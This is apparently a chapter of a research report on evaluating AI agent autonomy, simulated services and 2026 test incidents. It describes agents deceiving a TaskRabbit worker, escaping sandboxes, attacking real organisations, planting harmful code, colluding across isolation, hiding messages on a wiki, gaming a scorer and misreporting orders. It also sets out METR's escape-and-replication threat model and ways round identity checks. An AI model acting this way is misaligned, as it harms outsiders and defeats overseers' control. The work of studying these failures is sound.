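| | Vending-Bench, first version | Project Vend, phase one | Project Vend, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | A sales formula | Anthropic staff | Anthropic staff in three cities |
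| Suppliers | Replies written by GPT-4o | Andon Labs, without the agent's knowledge | Sellers found online, with a human check before each purchase |
| Physical work | A second agent | Andon Labs staff | Andon Labs and Anthropic staff |
| Financial result | Large differences between runs | Lost money | Few loss-making weeks by the end |

The customers and goods in phase one were real, but the agent's email tool could not send messages to the outside world, and Andon Labs answered as the wholesaler. The agent also did not have to rent premises, register a company or open an account to receive payments.

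The agent found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items. But it turned down a customer who offered $100 for drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave away stock, and told some customers to send payment to an account it had made up. After staff pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, the agent announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

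The phase two report on Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a switch to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and new tools for tracking customers, seeing what each item had cost and collecting payment before ordering. Anthropic also gave the agent new instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. It added another agent to act as chief executive, which approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

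Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared, but the model, the tools and the instructions had all changed, so the comparison cannot show which change helped. Anthropic also noted that the customers, who were its staff, had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. The agent still needed a human to make purchases, and that person may have stopped some bad orders.

In the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, the agent had $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Reporters talked it into giving away its stock, and the business went bankrupt. Its purchases included a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. A PlayStation 5 costs far more than $80, so presumably someone approved that order or raised the limit.

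### Failures that needed real customers

The most distinctive failures in the real shop came from conversations with people, and could not have occurred in the first Vending-Bench, which simulated customers with a formula. Staff talked the agent into giving discounts and free goods. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and the agent ended up announcing that a member of staff had won the job. Another employee proposed fixing a price for onions months ahead, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the agent tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

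Agents behaved strangely over long runs in both the real shop and simulations. The agent in Project Vend claimed to have visited a fictional address and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer, and the report to the FBI came from earlier simulated runs. Agents also made mistakes about orders in both settings. Ahead of a conference in 2026, a shopping agent from Andon Labs took requests from about 25 Fortune editors and reporters. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the agent lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't.

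The real customers were not typical. Anthropic staff immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, and the reporters' job was to test it. Project Vend is therefore good evidence of how an agent handles people trying to exploit it, but weaker evidence of how much it would earn from ordinary shoppers. In simulation, the agent can exploit the customer instead. Opus 4.6, for example, promised a simulated customer a refund and then decided not to pay it.

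### From a fridge to a shop and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna was given $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna also had a corporate credit card and internet access. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two people.

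Andon Labs' founders signed the lease, and the company formally employs the workers, with guaranteed pay. This backing is probably the most valuable resource Luna was given. A landlord or job applicant could rely on an existing company with owners who would answer for its debts, so Luna's success at hiring is weak evidence that an agent without such backing could do the same.

By September the balance had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The shop had lost $40,000 in five months, or $8,000 a month. At that rate the remaining money would run out in under eight months, though it could last longer if some of the $40,000 was one-off spending on opening the shop.

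Accounts conflict on how independent Luna is. Petersson told Fortune that his company's agents run businesses without a human decision-maker, but SFGate's reporter found that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. One of the shop's workers told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Petersson said of the office vending machine that humans could not do much better than the agents, but he considers it a much easier business than a shop or café.

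### The worker GPT-4 tried to hire

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known case of an agent contacting an outsider. OpenAI had given the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the parent organisation of ARC Evals, early access to GPT-4, and ARC was assessing whether the model could replicate and acquire resources on its own. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs marketplace, to get a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to block bots) solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 denied it and claimed to have a visual impairment.

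In the published part of its prompt, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) told GPT-4 that it could not solve these puzzles and that it wanted an account with 2Captcha, the puzzle-solving service. ARC then instructed it: "Your task is to hire a human to make a 2Captcha account for you". Many retellings nevertheless suggest that the model devised this plan. The prompt also included a TaskRabbit account with an email address and password. ARC provided a debit card with a $250 balance, according to *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a commentary based on ARC's documents.

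The researchers thus chose the obstacle, suggested the way around it and supplied everything the agent needed to hire somebody. GPT-4 wrote the messages to the worker. It also reasoned, where the worker could not see, that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and it made up the excuse. The episode is evidence that the model would deceive a person to finish a task, but it is almost no evidence that the model could obtain an identity or money. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also stresses how much the researchers contributed, and reports ARC's conclusion that GPT-4 was too unreliable to replicate on its own.

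### Would money and identity checks stop an uncontrolled agent?

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR considered agents that escape human control, earn money and spend it on computing power for more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to their doing so on a large scale. As a possible source of income, METR pointed to email scams that trick businesses into sending payments. Agents that took 5% of that market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

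METR accepted that such agents would have no legal identity, which could make it harder for them to buy processors. But it thought basic identity checks would probably not stop them, and that they could buy consumer graphics cards instead. It also concluded that competent agents could hide most of their machines from the authorities.

The argument is about agents that are already competent, so weaker agents' failures do not refute it. The 5% is also an assumption. It shows how much money exists, but it does not show that agents could win that share from human criminals, who can also use AI.

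Later evidence on identity is mixed. Every model that AISI tested in RepliBench failed the simulated identity check, and in a 2026 test an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 looked for a phone number and funds, so lacking them was still an obstacle. Real checks vary, though. Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identity. Mona did have a real business behind it, so this example shows a missing check rather than an agent defeating one.

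Running many copies could also help agents get past checks. If a check stops 99% of attempts and 300 copies each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is 95%. In practice the attempts would be less independent, because a provider that notices one suspicious application can block similar ones. But agents can use a single account to pay for many machines, and one human accomplice can open several accounts.

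There is less evidence on money. Andon Market was losing money after five months, and the office shop became profitable only with free premises, human labour and a person approving purchases. These results suggest that agents would have struggled to support themselves through honest retail. They are weak evidence about METR's scenario, which relies on fraud and which nobody can ethically test on real victims. Identity checks look like a real obstacle for today's unassisted agents, but a poor reason to assume that a more capable agent, or one with a human helper, would fail.

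### Consent, disclosure and approval

The student in ARC Evals' phishing task had agreed to take part, and the staff who haggled with the office shop knew they were dealing with an AI. The TaskRabbit worker did not know this, and the AI Incident Database lists that worker among the parties allegedly harmed. Suppliers and officials usually haven't agreed to take part either. In Stockholm, Mona sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen, and they returned it for revision. Mona also often sent suppliers several emails marked as emergencies to correct its own orders.

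Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called such experiments unethical because they take time from people who have not opted in. He wants human operators to approve any outbound action that affects others. The harm in each case may be small, but outsiders do extra work for the tester's benefit.

Disclosure solves only part of this problem. When an applicant at Andon Market asked why the interviewer's camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. The answer was honest, but the applicant had already given up time for the interview. A disclosure in the job advertisement would have let people decide before applying. Even then, somebody who needs work may not feel free to refuse, which is why the guaranteed pay matters. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna forgot its own attendance policy and then, in August,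 dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

Testers can instead pay people recruited in advance to play suppliers, customers or officials. This keeps much of the unpredictability of human conversation without imposing on strangers. But people who know about a test may behave differently, as Anthropic's staff did when they tried to break the shop.

The main objection to approval is that it makes the test less autonomous, because the agent has to wait for permission and a reviewer who blocks mistakes improves the result. Suppose an agent proposes 40 purchases that would together lose $50. If the reviewer blocks two that would each have lost $100, the business makes a $150 profit instead, and the whole $200 difference is due to the reviewer.

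Andon Labs raises a further objection in its Y Combinator company profile, *Andon Labs*, which states that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". Reviewers who see hundreds of routine requests may well start approving them without much thought. Such approval has little effect on the agent's autonomy but also gives outsiders little protection.

Testers can answer much of the first objection by limiting what reviewers do. A reviewer who can only allow or block a message helps the agent less than one who can rewrite it or suggest another approach. Even a refusal gives the agent information, so the tester should record each one and what the agent did next. The published result can then include the number of requests, the number blocked and an estimate of the score without the blocks. Time spent waiting for a reviewer should not count against the agent's time limit.

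Reviewers can also limit approval to actions that could waste a stranger's time or money, such as job offers and orders. The agent still does most of its work alone, including steps that affect nobody, such as reading a public price list. The test cannot measure how the agent would treat outsiders if nobody could stop it, but a tester can study that with simulated people or paid volunteers.

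## Simulated services in place of real ones

A simulated service is a stand-in that the evaluator builds for an outside service such as a cloud provider, a bank or an email company. It lets the agent sign up, spend money and write to strangers without affecting anyone outside the test. The result is useful only if the agent would have done about as well, and behaved in much the same way, with the real service.

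### How testers build a stand-in

Programs use most online services through an interface that accepts a fixed set of requests, each in a set format. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) copies these interfaces for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and the messaging service Slack. The copies accept 198 types of request and return the same error codes as the originals. If the agent will use a browser, the tester has to copy the web pages as well.

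A simulated service also needs to save the changes an agent makes. Each of these five services keeps a database, so a message the agent sends shows up in later searches. Every run of a task starts from the same saved database, and the software scores the agent by checking what changed in it. With a real service, testers can rarely see the whole database or reset it.

Li and colleagues checked their stand-ins by recording requests and responses from real accounts and comparing them with what the stand-ins returned. They found and fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real interfaces. They deliberately departed from the original in one place, adding nine requests to the Google Docs stand-in to make it simpler for agents.

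Simulated services can easily get error messages wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated tools for personal apps with the real ones, starting both from the same data. The simpler of its two simulators returned generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes. An agent that reads only "request failed" can't tell whether to correct a card number or wait a minute. Delays matter too, because if a simulated server starts instantly, the test can't show whether the agent would wait for a slow one or order a second.

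Testers can use a script or a language model to play the people behind a service. A script gives the same replies in every run but can't handle an unexpected question, while a model can answer anything but may contradict what it said earlier. A model can also simulate the whole service by making up the output of every command. The tester then has almost no software to build, but the model has to keep an invented world consistent over hundreds of steps.

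### What a copied sign-up page leaves out

Autonomy tests need stand-ins like RepliBench's AWS sign-up task, which uses simulated email and text-message codes. The table shows how such a task could change if it left out a feature of a real cloud sign-up.

| Feature left out | Likely effect on the task |
|---|---|
| Fraud checks on the customer's card and network address | Easier, because the stand-in accepts customers the company would reject |
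| A puzzle that blocks bots | Easier |
| Codes that arrive late or expire | Easier |
| Error messages that name the faulty field | Harder, because the agent has to guess what went wrong |
| A phone call as an alternative to a text message | Harder, because one blocked route ends the attempt |
| Other companies with laxer checks | Harder, because the agent can't take its business elsewhere |

The omissions don't cancel out predictably, so the tester has to measure their overall effect. Omitting a fraud check that would reject every agent outweighs all the other omissions, while a missing error message may delay a good agent by only a minute.

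### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is the agreement between an agent's results in simulation and its results on the real service, for the same tasks. Let sᵢ be the agent's success rate on task i in simulation and rᵢ its rate on the real service. Over n tasks, two averages are useful:

average gap = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − rᵢ)

average disagreement = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − rᵢ|

The average gap between scores on the simulated and real services shows whether the simulation is too easy or too hard overall. The average disagreement ignores the direction of each task's error, so it also counts errors that cancel out in the gap. If a simulation is 20 points too easy on half the tasks and 20 points too hard on the rest, its average gap is zero but its average disagreement is 20 points.

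To estimate these figures, testers can choose tasks that an agent can do for real without harming anyone, such as renting a small server through the tester's own account. They run the same agent with the same scaffold on the real and simulated services, close together in time. Both services also need the same starting data. *MCP-Persona* points out that a task may fail in a simulator only because the simulator lacks a user who exists in the real account.

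Suppose the agent attempts 60 such tasks once in each setting. It passes 24 in both, fails 18 in both, passes 14 only in simulation, and passes 4 only on the real service. Its success rate is 63% in simulation and 47% on the real service, a gap of 17 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 30. The simulation is probably too easy, but 60 tasks are too few to determine by how much.

The two results differ on 18 tasks, or 30%, but some of those differences are due to chance. If an agent's success rate on a task is p in both settings, one run in each setting will give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is one half. Testers therefore need repeated runs in each setting, to see how often two runs on the real service give different results.

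A good result on harmless tasks may not carry over to the rest of the test, which includes forging documents and deceiving strangers. A company's fraud checks are probably the hardest part of its service to simulate.

### Paired studies so far

No published study seems to have run the same autonomy tasks on both a simulated and a real cloud provider. Li and colleagues compared individual responses, not agents' scores. *UniACE* paired scores on live web pages with scores on stored ones, but its snapshot also changed what the pages contained.

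The best paired evidence concerns simulated people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models in the role of the customer, using the same agent and 165 customer-service tasks in which a language model normally plays that role. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

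Zhou and colleagues compared outcomes by sorting the tasks into five bands of difficulty and averaging the absolute gaps in success rate across the bands, weighted by the number of tasks in each. Different groups of people differed by 8.1 points on this measure, so a simulator could hardly be expected to do better. GPT-5.1 differed from people by 17.2 points. GPT-4o differed by only 9.6, even though its communication style was one of the least human of the 16 models in the main results, so testers can't judge a simulated person's fidelity by whether it sounds real.

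Seshadri and colleagues ran a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which summarizes the study, reports that switching the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Subtracting a fixed number of points from a simulated score would therefore increase the error on hard tasks.

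### When the agent recognises the simulation

Even an accurate simulation can give misleading results if the agent notices that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The agent may refuse to continue, as some models in RepliBench did. It might also behave better than usual because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Such counts miss any awareness that the model doesn't write down. Failure First, a third-party website, lists unwritten awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at about 29% and attributes the figure to Anthropic's system card, the safety report published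 with the model. The 20.6% and 29% figures measure different things, so they don't show a trend.

Anthropic later studied what models do when they think they are in a simulation. It built simulated cybersecurity exercises that the agent could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to treat everything as simulated, and in the other 24% it took the computers to be real but the people to be bots or actors.

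The models were right that their targets were fake, which makes the results hard to interpret. A model that attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake may be harmless on a real network, but a model may also call things fake because that lets it carry on with the task. Anthropic didn't rule out either explanation, and it warned that its automated tester had tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates of such behaviour.

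### When the agent takes a real system for a simulation

The opposite error, mistaking a real system for a simulated one, is more dangerous. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models under test had attacked real systems, in some cases while describing them as simulated. To find out whether Mythos 5 could have told that the systems were real, Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each output from the original run separately, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

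Anthropic then replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its attack, editing the evidence about whether the target was real. With stronger signs of a real system, the model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead with the attack about 45% of the time, much as before. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

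So a model's statements about whether its surroundings are real are a poor guide to what it will do, and making a simulation more convincing may change what the model says more than how it acts. However, these replays began partway through a run in which the model had already left its intended environment, and a fresh run might go differently.

### The AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra

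*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), published by AISI in September, describes a test in which everything the agent interacted with was simulated. The researchers gave OpenAI models difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, to see whether a model would attack outside software projects without permission. They designed the test after several incidents on real systems, including one in AISI's own testing.

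Souly and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios with the help of an automated pipeline and ran each one five times, for up to 200 turns per run. Other language models, mainly Claude Opus 5, made up the result of every command and played every outsider. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, as if the agent had been working for hours. The researchers switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that would normally block such activity.

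According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced only some of the scenarios. These runs count as complete attacks even if the simulated owner of the software rejected the code. The rates might have been higher with longer runs, because models sometimes ran out of time at an earlier stage, often after failing a simulated bot check. Astra found a bug in one of those checks, so the simulation may have stopped some attempts that a working check would have let through.

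The 29.2% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to bring out this behaviour. The wording of the rules also made a large difference. On the ten scenarios that had brought out the behaviour most in early testing, Astra went as far as delivering harmful code in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

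In those ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. No operator was there, so AISI's testing software always replied with its standard automated instruction to proceed using best judgement. Astra treated that reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that it was automated. An operator who answered "no" might have stopped some of these attacks. But many real agents also run with nobody watching, so the missing operator is partly realistic.

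Souly and colleagues considered simulation awareness the main potential limitation. Astra correctly pointed out some mistakes in the simulation, and it seemed to question whether the simulation was real more often than the older models did, which may explain part of its higher rate. It also claimed mistakes that weren't there, such as when it counted 63 characters in a string of 64 and called the string synthetic. Sometimes it attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real.

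OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about Astra, reporting that it stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's tests included a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Both findings could be true, since an agent may respect limits in everyday programming and break them when an exercise has no permitted solution. Neither simulation can show how often agents face tasks with no permitted solution in practice.

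### When a simulation is enough

Much of what an autonomy test measures happens on machines that testers can reproduce almost exactly. A Linux server in a sandbox runs the same software as one rented from a cloud company, so an agent that can set up the sandboxed server can probably set up the rented one. Simulated runs are also independent and easy to repeat. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes about 300 runs, and no cloud company would tolerate that many fake sign-ups. In a simulation, the agent can also finish a harmful action that a reviewer would have to block on a real service.

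Simulations are not always easier than the real thing. AISI's Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates a well-defended company with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run. The range had no human defenders, and a mistake in its router settings gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. But it also had no staff to trick and no neglected old systems, both of which attackers often exploit. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

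The strongest objection to simulated services is that they contain only the difficulties their builders thought of. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed real and simulated signals and had no solution within its scope. It added one after its models had attacked real systems in that situation. The AISI test of Astra also drew on incidents that had already happened. A simulation based on past incidents is good for checking whether the next model repeats a known failure, but it is much less likely to reveal a new one.

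The objection that an agent may recognise a simulation matters more for some tests than for others. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave. Recognition has a limited effect on tests of ability as long as the agent keeps trying, which testers can check in the transcripts. In tests of misbehaviour, recognition can change how the agent acts, so the rate measured in a simulation is better evidence that a behaviour is possible than of how often it would occur.

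A simulation is usually enough to test an agent's ability at steps that depend on its own work, such as installing software. When success depends on how a company's fraud team responds or whether a stranger becomes suspicious, the simulation can only reproduce the tester's guess about what they would do. A cloud provider could replace that guess by agreeing to run its real checks on an agent's application without opening a live account. Its staff would know to expect applications from agents, but its automated checks could process them like any others.

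## Harm caused when tests reached real systems

In 2026, agents under test attacked or interfered with several real organisations. Most were doing cybersecurity exercises, not autonomy tests, but both can give an agent a shell, many hours of running time and a network connection. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the failures differed. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI had allowed internet access on purpose.

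| Tester | Intended access | Actual access | What the agents were told | How it came to light | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open internet | Open internet | To solve an exercise, with no stated limits on internet use | AISI's general security monitoring | Open-source developers and GitHub |
| Anthropic | No internet | Open internet | That they had no internet access | Anthropic's later review of transcripts | Organisations whose systems the agents entered |
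| OpenAI | Software packages only | Open internet, after an escape | To attack a test program through a specified flaw | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| Trajectory Labs, with Google's Gemini | A live website, then a copy of it | The live website both times | To get answers that did not exist, and never to stop | Epoch AI noticed the activity | Epoch AI |

### AISI's deliberate internet access

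AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted exercises on two cyber ranges. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and because a skilled human attacker would have it. AISI also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised the technical report, the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet".

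AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. But the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials it had left online.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project and deceived its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code. A diagram from the technical report, reproduced by Willison, shows that a suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment and that the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that some of these attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

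Mistakes in some prompts led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the exercise without going out of scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks encourage agents to break rules, but it found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution, so the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour. The lack of a prohibition doesn't fully explain it either, since nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone.

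Willison was not surprised that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Scientific American that the experiment was good science and reasonable practice, but that AISI should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. The set-up explains how the agents could reach strangers, but not why one model did so far more often than the rest. The five models with no recorded out-of-scope actions may have been better behaved or less capable of finding ways to reach real systems.

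### Anthropic's unintended connection

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that agents in six of those runs had broken into three organisations. The prompts had described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the exercises. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by publication, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

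The three models responded differently when their targets began to look real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, but carried on. It had assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the exercise's fictional target had the same name. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself into believing that everything was simulated.
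- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic initially suggested that newer models might be responding more appropriately, but its later tests weakened that interpretation. When Anthropic replayed parts of the research model's run, the model continued its attack in most of the replays, so it may have stopped originally by chance. The three models had also faced different exercises.

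The Mythos 5 run is particularly relevant to autonomy tests because the agent had to acquire accounts for itself. To publish a software package, it needed an account on a public registry, which required an email address. The email providers it tried first required a phone number. The agent looked for a free number, then for money to buy one, including by trying payment credentials and searching for cryptocurrency. These attempts failed, but it eventually found an email provider that let it sign up. The harmful package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems exposed a security company's credentials, which the agent used to enter that company's database.

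The agent had no phone number or money, which delayed it but did not stop it. It spent about 260 of its 1,881 actions looking for them. It needed only one provider with looser requirements, which supports METR's view that basic identity checks would probably not stop a competent agent.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that the first review had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. It also withdrew its July claim that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, and AISI plans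 to have METR review its case too.

Anthropic's incidents all occurred in exercises built by the same vendor, Irregular. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff had checked the fictional company's name but missed a little-known real website with a matching address. Irregular says that models from several of its customers were involved. Meta also disclosed that a testing error had connected one of its models to the internet, and that the model had then exploited a weakness at another company. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes "three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and presents this as a supply-chain problem. That explains well how models from several developers got the same kind of unintended access, but it doesn't explain what they did with it.

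### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI had tried to restrict its agents by letting them reach the outside world only through an internal package proxy, according to Siddik's *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026). The agents got past this restriction and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected an intruder that stole data over several days, and that the company alerted the FBI. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune (2026).

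METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited.

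Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had found a way to produce the answers, but believed that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended method. They attacked partly to get around this check, which METR understands OpenAI had never implemented.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The roughly 1,300 transcripts they had were so long that the three delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It is good evidence of how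 the agents behaved during the attack, but it does not independently confirm OpenAI's account of everything that happened.

### Incidents that outsiders noticed first

In September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers during a timed test. According to SiliconANGLE, a moderator had found the messages in June and begun deleting them, and the agents responded by creating backup pages. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more such sites.

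In the case involving Google's Gemini 4 Argon, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested how agents would handle an impossible task by asking them to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark named in the task. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language article based on reporting by BleepingComputer, describes repeated attempts to obtain administrators' credentials and confidential grading records. Some agents impersonated staff. When the researchers substituted a local copy of the site, some agents recognised it as a copy and got back to the real site. Epoch AI could not independently confirm which model was involved.

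Nobody had asked the agents to hack anything when they made the later attempts on Epoch AI's website. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American in August, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." That explains much of what happened in the cybersecurity exercises, but not these attempts. An autonomy test that asks an agent to earn money or obtain an account could therefore also lead to hacking that nobody requested, especially if its instructions discourage the agent from giving up.

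### Why 8% and 0.004% cannot be compared

AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Anthropic's July review found breaches in 6 of 141,006 runs, or 0.0043%. The first rate is about 1,900 times the second, but that ratio does not measure the relative danger of the tests.

AISI's count included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which an agent gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's count might fall to zero or one, depending on whether the agent's brief access to a stranger's isolated environment qualifies.

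The denominators differ even more. Every AISI run had open internet access and used one of two difficult exercises, and more than a third of the runs used Mythos 5. Anthropic's total included every run in its review where Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it had any reason to use it. A better denominator would be the number of runs of the faulty exercises. If there had hypothetically been 600 of those, six affected runs would be 1%.

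The rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. After Anthropic's later search, there were seven known affected runs among 481 million transcripts, or about 0.0000015%. The number of known affected runs had risen by one, but the rate had fallen by a factor of about 2,900 because most of the added transcripts were unrelated to these exercises.

OpenAI's incident does not give a usable rate either. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents that exchanged messages, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all. Siddik concludes that neither the OpenAI nor the Anthropic record shows how often such incidents recur.

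Even when the rate per run is low, the chance of an incident can still be substantial if testers run an exercise thousands of times. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of producing at least one incident.

### Deciding on access and checking it

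AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. This rule would probably have helped in July, because the agents needed the connection mainly to download tools, and a package proxy or stored copies might have been enough. Anthropic goes further in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), asking outside evaluators to run cybersecurity tests with no connection except to the model itself, unless a particular test needs more.

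Case-by-case justification does not address access that nobody knows exists, as in the Anthropic and Meta incidents, so testers also have to try every network path before a run. This check has to include the other machines and accounts that the agent might reach. Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during the exercise, so a check from its starting machine alone could have missed the connection.

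Anthropic also wants evaluators to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to get out, under close human supervision and without internet access. This is the pre-run check most likely to have helped OpenAI, whose agents exploited a previously unknown flaw. It cannot prove that a sandbox is secure, because in several thousand later runs the model may find a weakness that it missed in the trial.

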